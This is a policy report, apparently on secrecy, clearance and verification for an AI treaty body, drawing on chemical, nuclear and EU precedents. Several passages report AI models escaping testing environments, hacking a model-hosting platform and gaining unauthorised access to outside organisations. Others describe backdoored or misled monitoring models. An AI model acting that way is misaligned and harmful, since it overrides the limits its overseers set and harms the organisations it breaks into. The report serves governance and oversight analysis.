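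Incidents leave less time for grading. If a model has escaped its controls by exploiting a flaw in common data-centre software, operators elsewhere may be running the same software. The secretariat should send all states parties a short warning, graded Restricted at most, that names the affected product and the steps to take. The full report, with the cause and any working attack, can stay Protected while engineers repair the flaw. If they are still working on it after 90 days, the owner can renew the grade.

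Security plans should never leave the site. An inspector can report that the site meets the agreed standard, or that it has failed and must correct the problem by a certain date, without describing the weakness. A state that supplies intelligence about another state would set the classification level of that intelligence, as states do for other information, but the level alone would not determine how much the accused state should see.

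### Harmless facts that add up

The OPCW recognises that combining or analysing sources can produce something more sensitive than any of them, so grading each fact separately is not enough. Staff writing a report start from the highest classification level among its sources and go higher if the combination reveals more.

AI declarations would offer many opportunities to infer secrets from published numbers that are not themselves secret. If a country declares 500,000 advanced chips and its commercial operators have separately published counts totaling 460,000, anyone can subtract and learn that about 40,000 chips belong to somebody else, probably the state.

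A rival can also use arithmetic to detect a secret method. If a site has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them for 90 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer then releases a model as good as one that took the rival ten times as much computation, the rival knows that a roughly ten times more efficient method exists, even though nobody has disclosed it.

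The OPCW stores information in a form that does not directly identify the plant, as far as verification allows. Code names would also help an AI treaty body, but they would not disguise a country's only site with 100,000 chips. The secretariat should also grade a database above its individual entries, so that one site's address is Protected but the complete list of addresses is Highly Protected. Before each release, somebody should compare the new figures with everything already public.

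Rounding can also help. In the subtraction example, if the state had published its total to the nearest 100,000, the true figure could be anywhere between 450,000 and 550,000, and an outsider would learn little about the remainder. Other governments could still receive the exact total in confidence.

A determined official can argue that almost any fact would be dangerous if combined with others. The secretariat should accept this argument only if the official names the other facts and explains, at least to a reviewer, what an adversary could conclude from the combination.

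### Over-classification

Officials have personal reasons to choose too high a level. They may lose their jobs over a leak, but rarely for restricting a document too tightly. The OPCW's rules also push levels up. Inspectors treat ungraded secrets as Highly Protected, and staff reports take the highest level among their sources. The Director-General considers possible harm, the benefits of openness and the needs of verification when deciding whether something is confidential, but only the harm and the advantage to others when choosing its level.

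Excessive secrecy makes findings worse because it keeps out people who could spot a mistake. An outside chip expert might recognise in minutes that a strange power reading comes from a cooling fault, but only if someone is allowed to show them the reading. Secrecy also slows work down. Under the OPCW's 2008 guidance, a government delivering a confidential verification document made an appointment, and an accredited representative handed over the paper in front of two staff members. The secretariat asked governments not to use email, ordinary post, couriers or fax. The current policy provides for secure electronic transmission, but each extra label still adds work, and an AI incident may need a faster response than an appointment allows.

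The best remedy is to grade smaller pieces of a document. The OPCW lets staff mark each paragraph separately, or put the confidential material in an annex, so that they can share the rest more easily. In an AI inspection report, the finding that a developer exceeded its computation limit could be marked Restricted, while the pages on its training software stayed Highly Protected.

Owners should also have to give reasons for restricting information. When American nuclear companies ask for special treatment of sensitive information under the IAEA agreements, the NRC requires them to identify the document, or the relevant part of it, and give their full reasons when they submit it. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with the IAEA. An AI treaty body could ask for one sentence for Protected material and a fuller statement for Highly Protected,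 naming the interest at risk (commercial secrecy, national security or public safety).

The OPCW already has to report each year roughly how many confidential items it received, produced, stored and shared. An AI treaty body could break these numbers down by level and by state. If one government put 90% of its pages at the highest level and similar governments put 10% there, that government might have unusual secrets, but the secretariat would know to question it first.

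### How fast AI secrets lose value

The chemical treaty calls for the "justified durability" of secrecy, which implies that a label should last only as long as somebody can justify it. In practice, the OPCW assumes that a label lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit. The Director-General may propose declassification from time to time, but a state can keep its labels in place by taking no action.

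This is tolerable for a chemical process that a company may use for decades, but AI methods can lose value much faster. If a training method hypothetically lost half its commercial value every six months, a quarter would remain after a year and a sixteenth after two. A five-year classification would then protect very little for most of its term, while still preventing outsiders from checking old findings.

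A two-year-old model may have no commercial value and still be able to help someone make a pathogen. Keeping it secret stops being useful only when defences have improved enough or freely available models can give the same help. A site's address stays sensitive until the site closes. Test questions lose most of their value once the testers replace them, and the harmless ones can then become public.

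Information should therefore be reviewed both on set dates and after events such as a model's release or the repair of a flaw. For ordinary commercial information, the treaty could reverse the chemical weapons treaty's default. The secretariat would warn the owner 60 days before the review date and lower the information by one level if the owner gave no reason for renewal. Restricted information would fall only to Official, so a missed letter could not make it public. Security plans, intelligence and information with a hazard mark should keep their levels until a reviewer decides otherwise, because a single automatic downgrade could do permanent harm.

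### Who should settle a dispute over a label

The OPCW has a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions. Governments nominate the members, but they serve in a personal capacity. The commission mainly handles disputes over breaches, although member states can refer other confidentiality disputes to it. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations, and it can impose a settlement only when two states in a dispute have agreed to arbitration. The members practise on invented cases, according to Melono, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague provides an independent registry. The secretariat has no ordinary way to ask the commission to overturn a state's confidentiality label.

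An AI treaty body should have an independent final judge of who may read disputed information. The owner of the information is a poor choice because it may be hiding a violation. The Director-General knows the subject better but wants the information for the secretariat's own work, and depends on large states for money and cooperation. A compliance committee would be worse still, because a rival government's nominee would have to read the disputed passage to decide whether they may read it.

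A better judge would be a panel of three from a standing commission like the OPCW's, with no members from the states involved and a technical adviser whom both sides accept. The panel would read the passage wherever the owner keeps it and decide its level and access tier within 30 days. The owner's label would hold until then. The decision would bind everyone inside the treaty system. The panel could add a hazard mark against the owner's wishes, but it could not order publication. The Director-General could send out a short safety warning without waiting for the panel.

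Powerful states may refuse to let the panel's three outsiders overrule them on national security. If so, the treaty could let a state keep its secrecy label and withhold information even after the panel finds that the committee needs it. The committee would then record that the state has not demonstrated compliance on that point. This is weaker than an order to disclose, and an innocent state with a real military secret might sometimes be left with an unresolved question on its record.

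## How do current AI laws and testing agreements divide access?

Much of what an AI treaty body learned would come from officials bound by their own member governments' secrecy rules. The European Union has the most detailed rules so far. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that part of the act through its AI Office.

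### Who sees what in the European Union

Developers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Under the code, officials and the public receive different versions of the same documents.

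A developer that signs the code must show the AI Office its full safety framework, which explains how it manages severe risks. It must also give the office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. Officials can therefore judge some of the raw evidence themselves, and the random selection prevents the developer from sending only favorable samples.

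The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The code does not require the developer to tell readers what it removed or why.

Even the AI Office may receive an incomplete model report, because a developer can redact information when national security laws require it, including the laws of countries outside the EU. If the United States classified a finding about biological weapons, an American developer could withhold it from the office without breaking the code.

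Article 78 of the act governs how officials handle the information they receive. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, they may request only data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. When police or immigration authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, they keep the technical documents on their own premises. Supervisors can demand immediate access or a copy, but only those with the right security clearance may read the documents.

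Deletion makes leaks less damaging, but it can prevent officials from rechecking old decisions. Under the code, developers should keep their main technical documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, so the company under scrutiny may have the only copy. A treaty body could keep a digital fingerprint of each file, which would let it detect any later change without storing the contents.

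The first of the Commission's three escalating enforcement powers is to request documents, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its purpose and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. Detailed rules for such tests have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

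Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can receive every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, including access to the weights if the test needs it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which keeps the test questions secret from the developer. But the same logs would show whether an evaluator had copied something, so a treaty body should have a third party keep them instead.

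| Reader | What they can see in the EU | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports | Developers may remove commercial secrets and details of safeguards |
| AI Office | Full frameworks and model reports, and other documents on request | National security laws may require redactions in model reports |
| Outside experts testing for the Commission | Whatever the test requires, possibly including source code and weights | Independence checks and a duty of confidentiality |
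| A company accused of a breach | The documents cited in the preliminary findings | Redactions protect other people's secrets |
| That company's named outside lawyers and experts | Nearly all the documents, without redactions | They may not share them with the company |
| Regulators outside the EU | Confidential information, where necessary | They need a confidentiality agreement with the EU or a member state |

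*Oxford Law Blogs* published a critique in 2025 arguing that Article 78 structurally favours trade secrecy. The July 2026 rules partly correct this in cases that could end in a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each deletion. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. It can also overrule a justified claim when disclosure matters more, after giving the company at least a week's notice. Under the chemical weapons rules, by contrast, a state's confidentiality label stays in place until that state agrees to change it.

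### How the AI Office has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said officials wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. She did not name the recipients. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

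The AI Office faced a harder case that summer after two incidents. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both companies volunteered documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

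By early December the Commission had taken no step beyond these requests and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The companies may have a defence, because the act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. A treaty body would face the same argument if its right to information began only when a developer released a model.

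The requests show that a regulator with legal powers can reject a voluntary disclosure and ask for more, but not that it can detect a false answer. According to Uuk, campaign groups and researchers pointed out in an open letter in November that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

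### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Companies design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims, as Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*.

SB 53 allows a developer to redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers might learn, for example, that two missing pages describe network defences, but no official automatically receives those pages. The attorney general would probably have to open an investigation to read them.

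Some reports go only to officials. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies, although the state has so few large developers that readers may be able to guess which ones were involved.

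The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 would have given officials more access by letting them request a developer's safety plan with only the redactions required by federal law. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

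Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds a check that California's law lacks. From 2028, large developers must undergo an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor with access to the full documents could tell officials whether the redactions were justified without showing them the secrets.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law based on these three. It would allow redactions to protect security, trade secrets and "proprietary information", a category that could cover almost anything a company owns. The proposal includes annual audits but does not mention a duty to explain redactions.

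For now, the federal government relies on its September agreement with AI companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the six signatories promised independent audits and stronger internal controls, with no announced means of enforcement. An independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on those controls.

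### What government testers receive and publish

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test models before public release because developers agree to it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with CAISI's predecessor, giving it access to major new models before and after release. The British government and OpenAI signed a broader memorandum in 2025 that is voluntary and not legally binding. The public announcement of the American agreements did not include detailed confidentiality terms, so outsiders can't tell from it whether a developer may delay or edit an unwelcome result.

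Testers often need more access than an ordinary customer has. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the British institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, as well as models that would answer harmful requests. Testers can measure what such a model can do without first defeating its refusals. They can send it questions over a network while the weights stay with the developer. There is no public sign that either institute has received the weights of an unreleased commercial model for testing. OpenAI also wants CAISI to have access to classified computing for its evaluations. Testing there would probably require a copy of the model on machines that the government or its contractor controls, which raises the separate question of custody.

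The British institute's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, shows what testers are willing to publish. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the network had no active defenders, as the institute acknowledged, the result might overstate the danger to a well-defended company. The institute described the simulation in general terms and did not publish the working attacks, so readers can't repeat the test.

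Under the federal law that OpenAI proposes, CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release, and developers would disclose the findings and explain their response. A company whose model failed a test would therefore write the public account of that failure. A treaty should instead let the testers write the summary, and limit the developer to requesting specific deletions for stated reasons.

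### When information reaches a treaty body through governments

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual sales, and in an emergency it can keep a model off the market. A treaty body would rarely have such powers and would usually have to act through the company's government.

This would work best when the government had no stake in the company. The Commission has little reason to protect the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. It might be more reluctant to investigate a European developer such as Mistral, and any government would hesitate to expose a developer that supplied its own armed forces. The company and the government could then both want to withhold the same document, the company to protect its sales and the government to protect its military advantage.

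Suppose a developer has ten serious incidents in a year. It reports eight to its national regulator and leaves out two because it decides they do not meet the legal definition. The regulator sends six reports to the treaty body and withholds two on national security grounds. The secretariat has no way of knowing about the other four incidents. If the treaty made the regulator list every report it withheld, with a date and a general reason, the secretariat would know that there had been at least eight. It would need an audit, a whistleblower or a complaint from a victim to find the two that the developer did not report. Victims may be the most useful source, because an AI agent can hack a company in another country, whose government has no reason to hide the incident.

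Existing laws could also stop willing officials from sharing information. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, but a treaty secretariat may not count as one. SB 53 lets California's officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't list foreign bodies. Governments joining an AI treaty would have to change their laws to permit disclosure to the secretariat, or they could sign the treaty and still be legally barred from answering its requests.

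The European code offers a better way to avoid the filter, because a developer can have its outside evaluators report directly to the AI Office on the access and resources they received when it submits its own model report. An AI treaty could extend this to test results and audits. The evaluator would immediately send the secretariat a numbered list of its findings, with one neutral line about each. The government would then have 14 days to object to particular passages before the rest of the report followed. It could still withhold a passage, but the secretariat would know which finding was missing and could ask for another way to check it.

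Governments could weaken this arrangement by licensing only friendly evaluators, so the treaty should let the secretariat choose evaluators from an approved international list. This might still fail for military systems, because a state could refuse to give a foreign evaluator security clearance.

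## Who would be cleared to see secret information?

A clearance is a formal decision to trust a person with information up to a given classification level. A state can refuse a foreign evaluator a clearance, but no treaty body has the power to decide who gets one. The decision rests on police files, financial records and interviews with people who know the candidate, and a secretariat can't obtain most of these without a government's help.

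International officials are also not supposed to serve any state. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or accept instructions from any government. If a Chinese engineer joined an AI secretariat with a clearance from Beijing, American officials would wonder whether Beijing was also giving the engineer instructions, and Chinese officials would have the same doubt about an American cleared by Washington.

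Two rivals can avoid the problem by inspecting each other with their own people. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that bilateral treaties used the states' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet factory and openly worked for their own government. Inspection in pairs becomes unmanageable as more states join, because each pair would need its own arrangement and 50 states form 1,225 pairs. Findings from a neutral secretariat are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. An AI treaty with many members would therefore probably need international inspectors and some way of clearing them.

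### Vetting at the OPCW, the IAEA and NATO

The OPCW bases access to confidential information on each employee's job. Every post has a written description of the information its holder needs, and a register lists the staff who regularly see each state's data. Access to Highly Protected information requires written authorisation in each case, and the secretariat records each time an employee opens a confidential file.

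Staff also sign individual secrecy agreements, which under the OPCW's confidentiality annex last for their employment and five years afterwards. The annex's general ban on disclosure has no end date. Most AI training methods would lose their value within five years, but a weapon recipe would still be dangerous after that, so an agreement covering information with a hazard mark should last as long as the mark does.

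The secretariat gives a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see information about that state's territory. The state can use that time to raise concerns, but the annex does not let it block an office appointment. The chemical treaty does let a state refuse a proposed inspector, but once the secretariat has announced an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from the inspection team.

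States have more control over nuclear inspectors. Under the 1972 model agreement, the IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector, and the state can object at any time afterward. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the governing board. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) quotes a clause that gives a state 30 days to answer each proposal.

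Iran has used this right aggressively. In June 2010 it objected to two inspectors. The IAEA (2010) expressed full confidence in their professionalism and impartiality. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several more, who had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, the agency's head, Grossi (2023), said that Iran had now removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He condemned the decision but conceded that the agreement formally permitted it. The dispute has since grown beyond personnel. After American and Israeli strikes in 2025 and 2026, the agency reported that it lacked access to Iranian nuclear sites (AFP, *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*). In November Iran was still rejecting unlimited inspections (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA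 inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

Under NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020), each member government vets its own nationals to an agreed minimum standard and sends NATO confirmation of the clearance. Investigators look back at least five years for a secret clearance and ten for top secret, or seven if they also conduct interviews. They consider crimes, serious debts, unexplained wealth, alcohol and drug abuse, past security breaches, and relatives through whom a foreign intelligence service could apply pressure. A clearance lasts at most ten years, or seven for top secret.

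The EU divides the work in a similar way. National authorities investigate, and the institution that employs the official then authorises access. Much of this work is administrative. United Kingdom Security Vetting's *International personnel security clearances* explains how security officers at NATO and the European Defence Agency can check whether their British staff hold a clearance. A new treaty body would need governments to let it make such checks, and some might have to change their rules first. Britain vets people for international purposes only in specific circumstances, according to the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021).

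NATO's clearance standard would need changes to work between rivals. It requires governments to judge a candidate's loyalty, including whether the candidate has any unauthorised association with foreign intelligence services that may threaten the alliance. In a treaty that included both the United States and China, nearly every candidate would come from a country that some other member regarded as a threat. A common check could still cover honesty, debts and criminal records, but it could not establish loyalty, because a government that wanted to plant an intelligence officer would report that the officer had passed.

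An AI treaty could combine parts of all three systems. The home government would check reliability, the secretariat would check shareholdings and past employers, and every member would see the list of proposed staff and have 30 days to object. To prevent mass removals like Iran's, the treaty could let each state reject up to 10% of the inspectors, or four on a list of 40, without giving reasons. A state that objected to more would have to explain why to an independent panel, and those inspectors would not see its secrets until the panel decided.

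### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

States have good reason to ask who really employs an inspector. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. National governments lent it most of its staff and kept paying them, according to the United Nations (2000). The commission accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles Iraq had imported, and it uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had concealed until 1995, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999).

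Iraq was good at hiding things, so the inspectors asked intelligence services for help. Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israel's Mossad to provide scanners that could tap the radios and mobile phones of Iraqi security units. Inspectors at first carried the scanners around the country in backpacks, according to TIME. At UNSCOM's request, the United States also installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages. American officials gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the intercepts that concerned disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Butler therefore did not see everything collected on UNSCOM's behalf.

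In January 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used information from this work to choose targets when it bombed Iraq the month before. A worse report followed in March, that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to its Baghdad office, and had used them to listen to Iraqi commanders. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this operation was unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate and took place without UNSCOM's knowledge. Butler and his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, denied knowing about it, and both feared that the charges would make later arms control agreements harder to verify.

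Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left just before the December bombing, so the revelations did not drive them out. But the revelations made it very hard to send the same organisation back. Russia called for its abolition, Butler decided not to seek another term, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, although the argument over sanctions also caused much of the delay.

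UNMOVIC hired most of its staff as UN employees, and its chairman could accept experts paid by governments only in special circumstances. Only the chairman and one office received intelligence from governments, and the office's head could share sensitive material only with people the chairman named. The Security Council approved a rule that intelligence must flow only from governments to UNMOVIC, as Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* reported. Inspectors could ask a government to clarify a tip, but they could not tell it what they had seen in Iraq in return.

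The inspectorate lost some of its expertise because of these reforms. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, expected to rehire some of the old inspectors for their institutional memory, but they had to compete for the posts and owe complete allegiance to the UN, according to Arms Control Today's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*.

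UN contracts alone would not have exposed the hidden antennas, because one government's technicians had installed and operated the equipment and nobody else could notice them. The panel that reviewed the inspections in 1999 recommended that the inspectorate obtain monitoring technology independently. If an AI treaty body's devices sat inside data centres, it would need to go further and have technicians from at least two rival states install and service each device together.

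### Recruiting people who understand AI

Most people who know how to train a frontier model work or recently worked for one of the few companies a treaty body would inspect. They may own shares in it, and many will hope to return.

They also earn far more than international officials. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior frontier AI engineers earn $500,000 to $3 million. A secretariat could create a separate pay scale for specialists. Fifty of them at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of the data centres they would inspect, but colleagues on ordinary salaries would resent the difference. Borrowing engineers who stayed on their companies' payrolls would be cheaper, but it would repeat UNSCOM's mistake, with staff paid by companies instead of governments.

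The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this limit for a brain drain. The limit also means that people who know secrets return to the job market. An inspectorate of 100 with a seven-year limit must replace at least 14 people a year on average, so about 70 former inspectors would be within the five-year secrecy period at any time. An AI treaty body should let good inspectors stay longer, since an inspector who stays cannot take a developer's methods to a competitor.

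A former inspector can leak a secret without meaning to. Suppose a developer is choosing among five training methods and has hired a former inspector who once saw a rival succeed with the third. The new employee may say nothing about the rival and still argue for the third method with unusual confidence. Nobody could prove a breach, and the employee might not be aware of one.

### Limiting the risk from each reader

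Cooling-off periods, which bar people from certain work for a time after they change jobs, can reduce this risk. A new inspector might have to sell any AI shares and stay away from a former employer's files for two years. A departing inspector might have to wait before joining any frontier developer. If training methods lose their value quickly, a two-year wait protects them much better than a one-year wait, but few engineers would accept two unpaid, idle years in such a fast-moving field. Paying full salary for one year after three years of service would add a third to the cost of each inspector. A wait also does little to protect secrets that stay dangerous, such as a working answer to a question about pathogens.

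Each restriction reduces the number of people who can be cleared. A secretariat might have 40 AI specialists, of whom 10 are nationals of the state under inspection and 12 used to work for the company, with 5 people in both groups. Excluding both groups would leave 23. If the state then rejected a third of them, about 15 would be left to cover every specialism. It may be wiser to exclude people who recently worked for the company and let nationals of the inspected state join a mixed team.

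Mixed-nationality teams make it harder for one government to slant a report or tamper with equipment, because somebody from a rival country is watching. They do less to protect secrets, since each added inspector is another person who could leak them. If every inspector independently had a 2% chance of leaking a secret, a team of two would leak it about 4% of the time and a team of five nearly 10%. The full team should therefore check the measurements and agree on the conclusion, but only two members from different blocs should read the most sensitive pages.

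The secretariat can also divide a secret between inspectors. One might examine the training data and another the code, so that neither could reproduce the model. But if a case depends on how the data and code fit together, somebody has to see both.

A cryptographic scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979 offers a stricter way to protect stored files. A computer hides the key to a file as the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and gives each of five officials a different point on the curve. If the curve is a parabola, any three points determine it and reveal the key. Two points fit a parabola through every possible height, so two officials working together learn nothing about the key. If no bloc has more than two of the five officials, none could open the file alone. But any three officials could keep the file shut by refusing to cooperate, and people who read it once it is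 open will remember what it says.

An AI model, unlike a person, can read secret information without retaining it. Inspectors could load a model onto an isolated computer at the developer's premises, have it search a million log entries for an undeclared training run, and then erase the computer. But it is hard to find a model that both sides trust. The best models come from the companies under inspection or their competitors, and a supplier could train a model to overlook certain evidence. The inspected company could also plant text in its logs to mislead the model.

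Two models from rival countries could search the same records separately, and human inspectors could then read every entry that either model flagged, along with a random sample of the rest. The inspectors would see a few hundred entries instead of a million. They would still need to read these entries because a state accused based only on a model's output would have good reason to reject the finding.

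### How a committee can judge a file it may not read

Compliance committees often consist of diplomats, who may have no clearance and no technical training. NATO lets national law govern access for ministers, members of parliament and judges, so some of them can read its secrets without a clearance if they have a need to know and have had a security briefing. An AI treaty could treat its committee members the same way, but a briefing would do little to reassure a company whose secrets a rival government's ambassador could read.

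At the OPCW, a seat on a committee does not by itself give a government access to confidential files. When a government needs confidential material for a particular dispute, beyond the compliance data that every member receives, the Director-General normally releases it only if the state that supplied it or that it concerns agrees. An AI treaty should not copy that rule for its committee, because an accused state could withhold decisive evidence from the governments judging it.

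There are at least three ways to inform members who can't read the file themselves.

| Method | Who reads the file | What other members receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared sub-panel | A few committee members | Their colleagues' assessment of the evidence | They must trust colleagues whom rival governments may have nominated |
| Briefing | Secretariat staff | A spoken account and answers to questions | The staff who built the case choose what to mention |
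| Certified summary | Secretariat staff and an independent certifier | The same written text for everyone | Members can't pursue a point that the text leaves out |

Suppose the treaty caps a training run at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the secretariat estimates from electricity records that a developer used 6 × 10²⁵. The estimate could be wrong by 25% in either direction, so the true figure lies between 4.5 and 7.5 × 10²⁵ and the developer may have complied. An official convinced of the breach might mention only the central estimate in a briefing. A certifier comparing a summary with the file should refuse to sign unless the summary includes the range. A sub-panel could also ask why the range is so wide and, if one electricity meter had failed for a month, send the inspectors back for another meter's records.

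Parts of the summary method already exist. If necessary, the OPCW puts inspection reports into less sensitive forms before sharing them beyond its secretariat and the inspected state. NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* (2012) encourages authors to put sensitive details in appendices so that the main text can circulate more widely. Independent certification would be new to both. UNMOVIC's College of Commissioners, which had 16 members according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, advised the chairman on reports to the Security Council. UNMOVIC's organisational plan let the chairman decide who saw the intelligence behind those reports, so the commissioners had no guaranteed access to it.

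A certified summary should be the normal method, because it treats all members equally and leaves a record to check later. The certifier should come from outside the secretariat, perhaps from the standing commission that settles disputes over labels. Briefings suit emergencies, when there is no time to certify a summary, but a written summary should follow within days.

When a finding of non-compliance depends on evidence that most members cannot read, a sub-panel should also examine the file. It might have five members, none from the accused state or from a state that supplied intelligence in the case, and all vetted in the same way as inspectors. The accused state could reject two nominees, and would also need a chance to answer the file, possibly through cleared lawyers. The sub-panel would tell the committee whether the evidence supports the finding, how strongly, and whether any of its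 members disagreed. If two of the five dissented, the committee should not find a breach on the secret evidence alone.

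## Can a claim be checked without revealing the secret behind it?

A sub-panel or a certified summary reduces the number of people who read a secret file, but somebody still reads it. A treaty body can sometimes avoid even that by asking a narrower question, such as whether a data centre carried out a training run of more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The state may be able to prove the yes-or-no answer without revealing anything else, whereas showing everything the data centre did last year would expose training methods, customers' data and perhaps military work.

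Arms control specialists have tried for more than thirty years to check claims about nuclear warheads without revealing the secrets behind them. Their main tool is the information barrier, which is equipment or a procedure that examines secret data and releases only an agreed answer.

### Checking plutonium in a closed container

Plutonium and uranium give off radiation, and measuring it with a good detector can reveal what a warhead contains and how its parts fit together. Nuclear powers won't let inspectors see this information. They also could not give it to an international agency, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other countries build a bomb.

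From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way around this problem for plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. In this Trilateral Initiative, inspectors would never see the plutonium or the raw measurements. According to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021), they would learn whether a container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than a minimum set for that facility. A gamma-ray detector would check the first two, and a neutron counter would help measure the mass. Plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project. A green light meant yes and a red light meant no, and the machine shut down if anyone opened it.

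The parties have to fix such thresholds in advance. An inspector who could choose them freely might ask whether the mass exceeded 4 kilograms, then 2, then 3. Each answer would halve the remaining range, and ten answers would narrow it about a thousandfold.

The negotiators also chose to confirm only that each object held enough of the right plutonium, not that it was a warhead or a particular warhead part. This was easier and revealed less, but it meant that a green light would not show that anyone had dismantled a weapon.

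Neither country used the system. The Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors and ended the project in 2002. Scientists from both countries kept working on a prototype until 2010. According to Mayhew, they demonstrated it and satisfied Russian security officials.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They built two barriers from a joint design and tested them in June 2009 on a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt, according to their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). Each barrier showed a red or green light and then deleted its data. A later version measured real plutonium, but their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still described it as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

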